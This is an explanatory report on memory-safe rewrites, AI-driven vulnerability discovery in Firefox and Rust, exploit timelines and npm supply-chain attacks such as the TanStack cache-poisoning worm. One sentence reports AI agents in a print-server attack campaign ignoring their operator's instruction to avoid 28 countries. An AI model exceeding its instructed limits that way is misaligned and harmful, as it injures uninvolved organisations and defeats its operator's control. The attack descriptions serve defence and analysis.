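Differential fuzzing also can't reveal a mistake that both versions make. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes such a case. The company Runtime Verification rewrote a small part of the Linux kernel, the parser that reads the description a USB camera sends when plugged in. The parser reads the description once to count the items and reserve memory, then again to store them. In 2024 it turned out that the count could be too small, which let a malicious device write past the end of the reserved memory. Attackers had used this flaw to help unlock phones. A buffer overflow had been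 found in the same parser 16 years earlier.

Klaus's team copied the C code exactly, wrote a safe Rust version with the help of language models, and compared the two. After some corrections, they found no differences in 54,019 runs that reached 93% of the code's branches. One earlier mismatch arose because they had compiled the C without a setting that the kernel uses. While investigating it, they noticed that both versions now gave the same wrong number.

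The number was the size of one video frame, which the kernel calculates as bits per pixel times width times height, divided by eight. The multiplication uses 32 bits, so it can wrap around. If a camera reported 32 bits per pixel and a picture of 16,384 by 8,192, the product would be 4,294,967,296, which wraps to zero, and the kernel would record that as the frame size instead of 512 megabytes. This can't corrupt memory, because the kernel bases its later copying on the memory actually reserved, but it can crash some systems. Someone else had reported the bug ten days earlier.

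Klaus's team automatically converted the Rust code into Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks each step of a proof. They proved that, for every input, the parser returns normally, stops in a controlled way or runs forever, and never causes undefined behaviour. Much of this follows from the code being safe Rust.

It would be more useful to prove that the parser never stops on valid input. The team has proved the central part of this theorem, that the count never falls short of what the second pass writes, which is the property that failed in 2024. In August 2026 the rest of the theorem still depended on four unproved statements. AI systems wrote some of the proofs, which is safe because Lean rejects incorrect ones. One AI system also found a counterexample to a statement that the team had thought obviously true.

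Even a finished proof of this kind wouldn't show that the Rust and C versions behave alike. The evidence for that is still the 54,019 runs. The proof would also cover only one parser, and that took specialists considerable effort. Proof may be getting easier, though. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* that Google DeepMind's agents proved security guarantees for the library behind the messaging app Signal.

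A sensible approach would be to use formal proof for small parsers and the unsafe code at language boundaries, and differential fuzzing for the rest.

### Programs in two languages

Most conversions will be partial, at least for years. In *Cross-Language Attacks* (2022), Mergendahl, Burow and Okhravi found that a partly converted program can be easier to attack than one written entirely in either language. The problem involves control-flow integrity, a defence that compilers can add to C and C++ programs. Programs often store the address of a function they will call later, and attackers try to overwrite these addresses. With this defence, the program checks each address just before using it and stops if it isn't legitimate.

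Rust code normally runs without the check, because Rust's other rules are supposed to make overwriting the address impossible. But the C and Rust parts of a program share memory, so an attacker can use a memory error in the C part to overwrite an address that the Rust part then uses unchecked. Mergendahl and colleagues analysed Firefox, which mixes the two languages, and found that real software contains opportunities for this kind of attack.

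This is a reason to convert code carefully, but only a weak reason not to convert it. The attack still needs a memory error in the remaining C, so each converted component removes some starting points. Building the Rust parts with the same check would restore the lost protection. Android has mixed Rust with C++ for years while its memory errors fell steeply, although error counts wouldn't show whether the remaining errors had become easier to exploit.

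### What limits the scale

The price of the AI is no longer the main obstacle. One of this autumn's two AI-written Rust versions of curl, a program and library for transferring data, reportedly cost $8,600 for 185,000 lines of C, or about 5 cents a line. At rates between that and Bun's 31 cents, converting 30 million lines would cost roughly $1.5 million to $9 million. The think tank IFP proposes a programme called the Great Refactor, which would use AI to rewrite important, under-resourced open-source libraries in Rust. Antipov (2026), in *Google родил терминатора для переписывания легаси*, reports that Gemini 4 Argon is already working on about 800,000 lines of kernel code, about 50% more than Bun had.

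Good tests are scarcer. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks repeating Bun's result takes a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how it will turn out. Anthropic (2026) suggests having the model build the missing tests by comparing the old and new versions. One of its engineers, moving a tool from Python to TypeScript, compared the two versions on seven realistic scenarios. The model then wrote its own tests and ran them overnight, four nights in a row. Anthropic also advises running the tests on deliberately broken code to confirm that they fail. This approach should work reasonably well for a command-line tool, but it is harder to apply to a C library inside a medical device, because the inputs that matter may come from hardware that the agents don't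 have.

Having people review the result is slow. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about a year to read Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust, a third of the labour Sumner estimated for porting it by hand. Sumner read a lot of the code himself but relied mainly on checking that the reviewing agents were catching real problems. That is probably acceptable for safe Rust. A project could ask people to read every unsafe block. Bun's unsafe blocks contain 27,000 lines, which would take a couple of weeks to read at that speed, or a few months if each line needed real thought.

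Maintainers also have to want the new version, and curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), does not want the Rust rewrites that AI agents produced. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, he argues that writing the code once was never the hard part, and that agents could do it only because curl has thorough documentation and thousands of tests. While the agents spent about three weeks producing 340,000 lines of Rust, the real project fixed a little over 200 bugs, and the copies have none of those fixes.

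Stenberg also counts 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl so far in 2026, of which a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14, or 17%. Whether that justifies switching to a Rust copy depends on how quickly the copy receives fixes. The other 67 vulnerabilities average six to seven a month, so a copy that received fixes two months late would have about 13 unfixed public flaws at any time. It would avoid 14 memory errors over most of a year, but switching to it would not be worthwhile because public flaws are easier to attack than undiscovered ones.

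A translated copy would be more useful if it kept up with changes to the original. Curl's developers make about 11 changes a day, and Stenberg agrees that agents could convert each one as it arrives. It is better for the maintainers to switch themselves, as they did at Bun and Ladybird, because then there is no second version to keep up to date. The GIFLIB project asks people on its site not to try to redesign the code, so Google's open-source Rust version protects only those who choose to install it.

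Embedded devices, the small computers inside machines such as routers and cash machines, are harder still. Many use processors that the standard Rust compiler doesn't support but that GCC, the long-established C compiler, does. A project to connect Rust to GCC would close much of this gap, but Antoyo (2026), in *rustc_codegen_gcc*, reported in September little progress in getting the project's changes accepted into GCC. Many embedded devices also rarely get updates, so a safer library would reach only newly built ones.

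Some C and C++ will probably remain whatever happens. Rebert (2026), who works on memory safety at Google, lists examples in *Memory Safety at Scale*, his slides for an April 2026 conference. They include the engines that run JavaScript in browsers and parts of operating systems and firmware that deal directly with hardware, where a language can't enforce its rules. JavaScript engines produce new machine code while they run, and rewriting an engine in Rust doesn't make that code safe.

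Code that can't be moved to a safe language can stay in C, with the compiler adding memory checks. Fil-C does this, but Rebert quotes estimates that programs need up to four times as much processor time and three to six times as much memory. That may be acceptable for an old accounting program, but it rules out Fil-C for most phones and small devices. Rebert's slides suggest that the move to memory safety could be finished by 2060, or by 2035 if AI speeds up software development by 10 to 100 times, though he puts a question mark after both dates.

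## Whether AI bug-finding removes memory errors faster than attackers use them

Even if the move to memory-safe languages finishes by 2035, the more optimistic date in Rebert's slides, people will depend on C and C++ for most of another decade. Until then, the safety of that code depends on whether defenders find and fix its memory errors before attackers use them. AI systems became very good at finding these errors in 2026, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has given one of the fullest accounts of what this means for a large, old codebase.

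### 271 bugs in one release

According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its engineers spent a few years using models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to check risky parts of the code, but too many of the reports were wrong for this to work on a large scale. Early in 2026, a scan with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 more, all found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Both figures come from Mozilla's announcement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

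Better models explain part of the jump, and the newer system's ability to test suspected bugs explains the rest. Mozilla built the system on its existing fuzzing infrastructure. Each copy of the model works in its own temporary virtual machine and searches one file, with instructions that amount to "there is a bug in this part of the code, find it and build a test that triggers it". The model reads the code, identifies what might go wrong, then writes and runs a test. A sanitizer can then confirm a memory error. Engineers don't have to look at suspected bugs that the model can't reproduce. The rest of the system removes duplicates, rates the bugs and tracks the fixes.

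Many of the bugs are sandbox escapes. To look for these, the model may change Firefox's source code, but only the part that runs inside the sandbox. This imitates an attacker who already controls one browser tab and is trying to take over the rest of the computer.

Mozilla doesn't say how many of the 271 bugs were memory errors. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, and it bases the high rating on signs such as a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds access. That suggests roughly two-thirds were memory errors, or more if many of the moderate bugs were too. Mozilla also published 12 sample reports, and at least eight describe memory errors. Five are use-after-frees, one is a read past the end of a buffer, and two can make the browser treat an attacker's data as one of its own objects.

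A bug's high rating doesn't mean an attacker could take over a computer with that bug alone, and Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to find out which bugs attackers could use in practice.

The system's failures also showed that one design change had blocked a whole family of attacks, which finding bugs one at a time can't do. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour, so Mozilla froze those templates in the privileged part of the browser. Its logs show that the models tried this route many times without success.

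### Whether the supply is running out

| Period | Security bugs fixed in Firefox |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 to 30 a month |
| February and March 2026 | 60 to 70 a month |
| April 2026 | 423 in the month |
| End of September 2026 | 76 in one update |
| End of October 2026 | 167 in one update |

The figures up to April come from Mozilla. Of the 423 fixes in April, 271 were for the Mythos bugs in Firefox 150, 41 were for bugs reported from outside Mozilla, and 111 were for bugs that Mozilla's staff found with the same system, other models or older methods. The September figure comes from Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026), and the October figure from TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026).

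The autumn updates are smaller than April's total, but the figures are not directly comparable. Firefox has had a faster release cycle since September, so each update collects fewer weeks of fixes. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) also describes a change in how Mozilla counts bugs. Mozilla used to group memory errors found by its own staff under shared CVE numbers, and Firefox 150 had three such entries covering 316 bugs. It now publishes an advisory for each bug, which would greatly increase Firefox's CVE count even if the browser had not changed.

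A better sign that bugs remain is that a different model found more. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had identified 81 previously unreported Firefox vulnerabilities, and OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes (EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*). Mozilla had already been searching with strong models for more than half a year. TecStudio's headline credits OpenAI's tools with all 167 fixes in Firefox 159, but the 81 would account for only about half of those, even if all 81 were included.

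Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, has argued that the defects are finite and that defenders can eventually find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. That is true of any single version of the code, but developers keep changing Firefox, and each stronger model may find bugs that the previous one missed. Mozilla wrote in May that it still had bugs to find and that it planned to scan new changes as developers submit them. If the scans work, they would catch many new memory errors before release.

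### What a 20-year-old bug implies

One of the sample bugs was a 20-year-old error in Firefox's code for XSLT, a language for converting documents between formats. A lookup in a table could trigger a second lookup that made the table grow. Firefox then moved the table to a larger block of memory and freed the old block while the first lookup still had a pointer into it. Rust's compiler would reject this mistake in safe code. Another bug, in the code for a form element called `legend`, was 15 years old, and triggering it required a careful combination of unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser.

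Such ages don't by themselves contradict the decay argument, that people gradually find the errors in old code. With an average lifetime of 4.1 years, about 0.8% of errors should survive for 20 years, which could be several in a browser. The number of bugs is harder to reconcile with the argument. If people find a steady fraction of the hidden errors each year, the number still hidden equals the number found each year times the average lifetime. At 25 fixes a month, Firefox would have had about 750 hidden security bugs with a 2.5-year lifetime, or about 1,230 with a 4.1-year one. The fixes in the table for 2026 already total about 800, without counting May to August or the other autumn updates. Some of those bugs must have been recent, but Firefox probably had at least about 1,230 hidden security bugs.

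So some old code looked safe because nobody had searched it well enough. Mozilla wrote in April that it hadn't seen any bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, but such researchers' time was scarce. This doesn't overturn Google's advice to prioritize writing new code in safe languages, since new code may still have more errors per line, and Mozilla gives no ages for most of the 271 bugs. Firefox is among the most thoroughly tested C++ programs in the world, so a C library that few people have ever fuzzed could have a great many hidden vulnerabilities even if few have been reported.

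### Memory errors in Rust's own foundations

AI has also found memory errors in Rust's standard library, which comes with the language and which nearly every Rust program uses. Microsoft's FORGE Lab scanned the library with an AI system called Hyenas and found several errors, including some that let a program written entirely in safe Rust cause undefined behaviour. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) sorts them into three patterns of misplaced trust in the library's unsafe code. The examples below are simplified illustrations, not the bugs FORGE found.

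- **Trusting code not to panic.** A library function might remove items from a list using a rule that the caller supplies. Halfway through, the list can briefly contain two references to the same block of memory. If the caller's rule panics at that moment, Rust's automatic cleanup runs on the half-finished list and frees the block twice.
- **Trusting code that users provide.** A function might ask a caller's object how many items it holds, reserve that much room and copy the items in without counting them. An object that reports three items and then supplies four causes a buffer overflow.
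- **Trusting the underlying system.** Unsafe code may assume that the operating system always behaves as its documentation promises, for instance that it never reports reading more data than the program asked for.

Rust programmers have known about the first two patterns for years, but Bae concludes that they are still hard to avoid. Bugs at the boundary with the system are "now within reach" of this kind of search. Overall, he thinks Rust sets a standard that is hard to meet but worth keeping.

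The Rust compiler has had errors too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests four ways of using models to find logic bugs, which rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for, and reports that the simplest ways worked best. In one, the model tries to prove a program correct, and the places where the proof fails point to bugs. Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026) reports that when the researchers asked for a proof that safe Rust is safe, Claude returned dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads freed memory without using any unsafe code. The compiler had accepted such programs for more than seven years.

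Programmers are unlikely to trigger the compiler bug by accident, so it probably caused few vulnerabilities. It matters more for dependencies, because a reviewer who checks only blocks marked unsafe would miss a memory error that a malicious author built from safe code.

These findings could make Rust look worse than it is, because people report memory errors in Rust and C differently (Kobzol, 2026, *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*). If any safe program could corrupt memory by calling a Rust library function, the library is at fault, even if no real program does so. If a C function corrupts memory because the caller passed the wrong length, the caller is usually at fault, because the function is working as documented. By Rust's standard, a large part of C's standard library would count as faulty.

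The evidence from Firefox and Rust suggests that AI search should reduce memory errors faster than other flaws. With a sanitizer, the model can check immediately whether it has found a memory error, while a missing permission check looks like normal behaviour. The new methods for logic bugs may narrow that gap. According to Faisal, the same work found more than 100 flaws in the part of Linux that checks small programs before running them in the kernel.

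### The time attackers need

Attackers don't have to find flaws themselves. When developers publish a fix, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack users who haven't updated. The security company Rapid7 found that in the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

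ThreatCluster's *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation*, a digest of other outlets' reporting, puts the average time from disclosure to exploitation at about 8 hours in 2026, down from 53 days in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with Rapid7's figure of 29% of exploitation starting more than a week after disclosure. The average would then have to be at least two days, unless attacks that began before disclosure are counted as negative times. The 8 hours may be a median, or may come from a very different set of flaws.

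Organisations patch flaws much more slowly than attackers exploit them. The credit-rating company Moody's found that known exploited flaws take a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). ThreatCluster gives Verizon's median as 43 days. If organisations patch at a steady rate, a median of 87 days means that about 5% have the fix after a week, and a median of 43 days means about 11%. The real share is probably higher, since some organisations treat exploited flaws as emergencies, but most systems are still vulnerable when the attacks start.

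AI reduces the work attackers have to do. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter post for the venture capital firm a16z, describes a campaign that began on 31 August, in which one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management server that schools and offices use. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents ignored the attacker's instruction to avoid 28 countries.

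Attackers sometimes don't need to see a fix to find the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found an unpublished flaw from a rough idea of what it was about. Open-source projects usually tell a few trusted people about a serious flaw while they prepare the fix. If a rumour is enough to find the flaw, that practice protects users much less than it used to. In October, two critical flaws in the web language PHP leaked early, and according to Ezra and Zhang, attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix was available.

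### Who has the strongest models

In April Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations, including Mozilla and Microsoft, so they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. This head start helps most with flaws that are hard to find. It does little to stop attackers from exploiting flaws that are already public. The print-server campaign, for example, used a cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

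Stronger models would still help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities on machines that haven't been updated. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities and, for 948 of them (55%), wrote a working exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. A company that updates its servers every three months would be exposed to most of these for weeks.

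There is less evidence of attackers using AI to discover new flaws. Zafran's *Google Confirms AI Built a Zero-Day for Mass Exploitation* (2026) covers the first case that Google's threat researchers identified, in May. Criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and Google worked with the software's developer to stop them. The flaw was a logic error that let attackers bypass two-factor login in an administration tool, so a memory-safe language would not have prevented it.

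Attackers have exploited only about 1% of the flaws that AI discovered, according to the company VulnCheck (Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI currently helps those who look for vulnerabilities more than those who exploit them. The 1% is less reassuring than it seems, because attackers exploit few CVEs of any kind. In 2025, CISA added only about five flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities for every thousand CVEs published. VulnCheck counts more exploited flaws than CISA does, so by its measure AI-found flaws may be somewhat less likely than average to be exploited. But they are also newer, so attackers have had less time to use them.

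Google expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once developers build AI bug-finding into their work, but deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, calls the transition "a critical window of risk". How long that window lasts depends on how quickly fixes reach users.

### How a fix travels

Firefox updates itself, so a fix reaches most users in a few steps. A fix in a library has to pass through the developers of the software that uses it. Suppose somebody finds a buffer overflow in a C library that reads images, and the library's maintainers publish a corrected version. A Python package contains its own copy of the library, so the package's maintainers must replace the copy and publish a new version. The developers of an application that uses the package must then update and release the application, and customers must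 install it.

Package managers such as Cargo can sometimes skip a step, but not when a package contains its own copy of the library or requires one exact version.

The delays add up quickly. The table assumes that each step takes 30 days on average and is equally likely to be completed on any given day.

| Days since the library's fix | Protected after one step | Protected after two steps | Protected after three steps |
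|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 90 | 95% | 80% | 58% |

If attackers start exploiting a bug within a week, almost nobody at the end of a three-step chain has the fix. Memory errors in libraries are therefore partly a supply-chain problem even when no package is malicious. Rust's standard library has the same weakness, because each compiled program normally includes its own copy. FORGE's fixes reach users only after developers update their compiler, rebuild their programs and release them again.

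Finding a flaw can even make users less safe for a while. Let $a$ be the chance that attackers would have found and used the flaw if defenders had never found it, $b$ the chance that they use it once the fix is public, and $u$ the share of users who still lack the fix when the attacks start. Publishing the fix reduces attacks if

$$u\,b < a$$

If $b$ is 1%, VulnCheck's rate, and 95% of a library's users are still unprotected when attacks start, the fix helps only if attackers had at least a 0.95% chance of finding the flaw themselves. If only 10% are unprotected, as might be true of a browser that updates itself, a 0.1% chance is enough. An obscure flaw that nobody noticed for 20 years may have had a very small $a$. Attackers with good models raise $a$, so leaving old bugs unfixed gets riskier every year. But AI also raises $b$ by making it easier to turn a fix into an exploit. Defenders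 can control only $u$, the share of users still unprotected when attacks start.

### Who does the repairs

Someone still has to fix every confirmed bug. Mozilla writes that more than 100 people contributed code to its effort and that it took many long days. At one working day per bug, April's 423 fixes would take 100 people about four days each, or one person nearly two years.

Wealthy companies can also struggle to patch bugs as fast as AI finds them. A ProPublica story, republished in Techdirt's *bug hunting*, describes a mid-May meeting at which a Microsoft manager told engineers that Mythos was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them. In April, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software.

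Outsiders who report bugs depend on the project's developers to merge fixes. FORGE Lab sent 59 AI-assisted reports to the Linux kernel's developers, who had merged 38 fixes by November, and 33 of the flaws had received CVE numbers (Zhang (2026), *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). FORGE showed that eight of the flaws could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. About a third of the reports had no merged fix, even though the kernel has many professional developers and the reports came from specialists.

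Most open-source projects have a single maintainer, often a volunteer. Until early 2026, maintainers' main complaint about AI was false reports. Mozilla points out that asking a model to find a "problem" takes almost no effort, while working out that a plausible report is wrong can take an expert hours. If 50 people each send a project one report and 45 are wrong, at two hours each the maintainer spends 90 hours on false reports while the five real bugs wait or go unread.

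Test cases solve most of that, because a maintainer can run one in minutes and see whether the program fails. They don't help with fixing the bugs, and as models improve, more of the reports are real and need fixing. A small library has far fewer bugs than a browser, but its maintainer may have only a few hours a week. Suggested fixes, such as those OpenAI sent to Mozilla, save time, but someone still has to check them. A tired volunteer who accepts code from strangers is in the position that Jia Tan exploited at xz.

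### Signs that defenders are ahead

The clearest sign would be that repeated searches of the same code find less and less. Firefox's totals can't show this yet, because the models, the release schedule and the counting rules all changed during the year. Two models searching the same version separately would give a much better estimate. If one finds $n_1$ bugs, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ bugs are on both lists, the total number is roughly

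$$N \approx \frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one model finds 100 bugs and a second finds 80, with 40 in common. The second model found 40% of the first one's bugs, so it probably found about 40% of all the bugs, which puts the total at about 200. Together the models have found 140, leaving about 60. With only 8 in common, the estimated total would be 1,000. The method tends to underestimate the total because two models are likely to find the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones. Mozilla could try it by running GPT-6 Cyber on an old release that still contains the 271 Mythos bugs and counting how many of them it finds.

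Falling yields would show that defenders are winning only if they appeared in the software that attackers target. All the AI-assisted attacks described here were on servers or the tools for running them, and a safer Firefox does not protect a school's print server. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation, as well as the types of flaw found. A useful yearly figure would be the number of exploited memory errors, split by whether a fix was available when the attacks began. If defenders were winning, attacks on unknown errors would become rare first, and most of the remaining attacks would be on users who hadn't updated.

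Those attacks would decline only if organisations patched faster. On 2026 figures, the median time to patch an exploited flaw would have to fall from 6–12 weeks to a few days for most organisations to have a fix in place before most attacks begin.

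## Whether supply-chain attacks can be prevented as memory errors can

Rust's compiler can reject a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory after giving it up, because the error is in the code itself, whatever the programmer intended. A compiler can't reject malicious code in the same way because malice depends on intent. For example, a backup tool and a program that steals passwords both read a person's files and send them to a server. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same JavaScript function for running commands appears in ordinary build scripts and in programs that give an attacker remote control of a machine.

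Tools can check who published a package, which system built it, and what its code is allowed to access on the machine where it runs.

### Controlling who publishes

Many projects publish automatically, using a token stored on their build server. Anyone who steals the token can publish from anywhere until the owner cancels it. Trusted publishing, which npm made generally available in July 2025, removes the need for a stored token. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which workflow file (a script that GitHub's build service runs) may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity, and npm exchanges that for a credential that expires within minutes (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*).

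With this setup, a worm that searches a developer's laptop finds no publishing token for that package. But the package's security now depends on the GitHub repository. An attacker who controls a maintainer's GitHub account, as in the ChainDrop attack on keyv, can use the project's own release system to publish a malicious version.

The link between npm and GitHub also had a flaw, because npm identified each repository by name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, somebody else could claim the old name and publish the package. Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages, most of them obscure, with several hundred downloads a month on average. In October 2026 GitHub announced that unused link settings now expire after 48 hours, and that the first successful release ties a setting to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub didn't say whether this covers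 settings that projects had already used, and nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw.

Staged publishing, which GitHub added in May 2026, keeps a new version private until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. This would probably have stopped the malicious releases of keyv, unless the attackers also had that second factor or Wray approved the releases without checking them. Staged publishing is optional, and a maintainer with a hundred packages may soon start approving releases in bulk. From around January 2027, tokens that skip the second factor will no longer be able to publish directly, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

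### Provenance and the TanStack attack

Provenance is a signed record of the repository, workflow and branch a package was built from. An attacker who steals an npm password and uploads a package from a laptop can't produce a record showing that it came from the real project's build. But this protects users only if their tools refuse releases that lack such a record.

Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative to npm's own package manager, has had an optional rule that refuses any version of a package with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier version. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested the rule on the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages and found that 16 would no longer install. A single release caused 14 of the failures, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an old version. The rule would also have missed most attacks in a census of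 npm malware, because only 17.5% of the attacked packages had earlier evidence to compare with. In a replay of past attacks, the rule flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers had enough access to have added the missing evidence to 15 of them.

In May 2026 attackers compromised TanStack's build process and published malicious packages with valid provenance. One of TanStack's web libraries has more than 12 million downloads a week. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, an outsider proposed a change to the project on the morning of 11 May. TanStack's build service automatically ran the outsider's code to measure how the change would affect the size of the software. The code put altered files into a cache that later builds reuse to save time. The attackers then emptied their proposal and closed it, leaving nothing for a reviewer to see.

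Eight hours later a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned cache, and the malicious code took the short-lived publishing credential from the build machine's memory. The project's tests failed, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but the malicious code had already published packages directly to npm. A second merge set off the same sequence. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, npm received 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

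All 84 had valid provenance naming the correct repository, workflow and branch. Unit 42 calls this the first documented worm to publish npm packages with valid provenance, though the build weakness behind it was already known. *CHASE* (2026), a study of package scanning, mentions a December 2024 case in which attackers used a flaw in a GitHub build to put a cryptocurrency miner into a popular image-recognition package.

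Unit 42 rated the TanStack records "Build Level 3", a high grade in SLSA, a standard for build security. The project that maintains the standard disagrees. Its *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, meaning a hosted service built the package and signed the record. Level 3 also requires that one build can't poison another's cache and that the code being built can't reach the signing credentials. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but it is right about this attack, which depended on the shared cache.

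Level 3 would not have stopped the attack on Red Hat's packages three weeks later. The attackers used an employee's GitHub account to put malicious code into the company's repositories without review, and the normal build turned it into packages with valid provenance. Even a perfectly isolated build service would have signed the same record. A signed record can prove which system built a package and from which source, but not that the source is harmless or, at Level 2, that only the project's own code ran during the build. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised package with valid provenance in September.

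SLSA also suggests requiring a signed record of who reviewed the source, which would address the Red Hat case. It describes independent rebuilders, who build the same source on their own machines and can compare the results. A rebuild of TanStack's packages would have differed from the poisoned ones, but a rebuild of Red Hat's would have contained the same malicious code.

TanStack's maintainers learned of the attack from an outside researcher about half an hour after the first malicious release. They think they were lucky that the malware broke their tests, since a quieter attack might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. According to SLSA, both runs that published malicious packages had failed, so an alert for releases from failed runs would have caught the problem in minutes. npm's rules prevented the maintainers from withdrawing most of the packages because other packages depended on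 them, so the maintainers had to wait for npm's staff.

The consequences of the TanStack attack continued after the packages were gone. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* describes how the attack reached the company, which makes monitoring software. Outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users. In June GitHub stopped less trusted builds from writing to the shared cache and changed a default that had made it easy to run outsiders' code. These changes close the route used against TanStack.

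### Switching off install scripts

npm 12, which came out in July 2026, blocks more than unapproved install scripts. It also no longer fetches dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the project allows it. The block on scripts includes the step in which npm automatically compiles components written in C or C++, which attackers had already begun to use in place of ordinary scripts. Users approve scripts package by package, and GitHub advises saving the approved list with the project. pnpm had switched off install scripts 18 months earlier, in January 2025, according to Robert.

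These defaults would have blocked the TanStack worm on users' machines. The poisoned TanStack packages loaded the worm through an extra dependency in a GitHub repository, and the packages it spread to used install scripts.

The change works well because few packages need install scripts. Guo and colleagues cite a figure of 2.2%, so a program with 1,000 dependencies would have about 22 that need approval. At the illustrative rate used earlier, one compromise per 10,000 packages a year, the chance that at least one of those 22 is compromised in a given year is 0.2%, compared with 9.5% for all 1,000. An attacker who takes over one of the other 978 can no longer run code during installation.

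That attacker can still put malicious code in the package's main part, but so far few attackers have needed to. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found that 94.4% of the malicious PyPI packages it discovered ran their malicious code during installation, and 4.2% ran it when a program loaded the package. Those shares will probably change as attackers adapt, and the September attack on MemOS already ran during normal use.

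Requiring approval for install scripts also gives less protection than it seems to. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, notes that npm shows the command each script runs but not which files it reads or which servers it contacts. npm skips unapproved scripts with a warning, so a package that needs its script to compile fails later, when the program tries to use it. A developer is then likely to approve the script without much thought. A coding agent can also run the approval command unless it is blocked from doing so.

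### Waiting and pinning

A waiting period keeps new versions of a dependency out of a project until they have been public for some time. The programmer William Woodruff argued for this in November 2025, as Willison (2025) describes in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. Attackers usually have only hours before somebody notices a compromised release, so people who install updates on the day they appear are most at risk.

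Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks and found that a strict one-day wait before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of them, or 88%. The sample includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up, so the true share may be lower. Suppose a project would otherwise install 100 malicious releases, and people catch 88 of them within a day and half of the rest by the end of the first week. A one-day wait would keep out 88 and a seven-day wait 94, so the extra six days would stop only six more.

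Waiting to install new releases helps less if everyone does it. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that the method relies on other people installing releases first and getting hacked. Suppose security companies find two thirds of malicious releases by inspecting new releases, and the other third come to light only because somebody installed them. If everyone waits, that third will stay hidden until the wait is over.

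| Wait | Kept out of 100 if few others wait | Kept out of 100 if everyone waits |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 88 | 59 |
| Seven days | 94 | 63 |

Paterson's objection is weaker where companies scan every release. Researchers flagged the malicious Tensorlake release within minutes. But no scan caught the xz backdoor. Freund found it because he was running the affected version and noticed slow logins.

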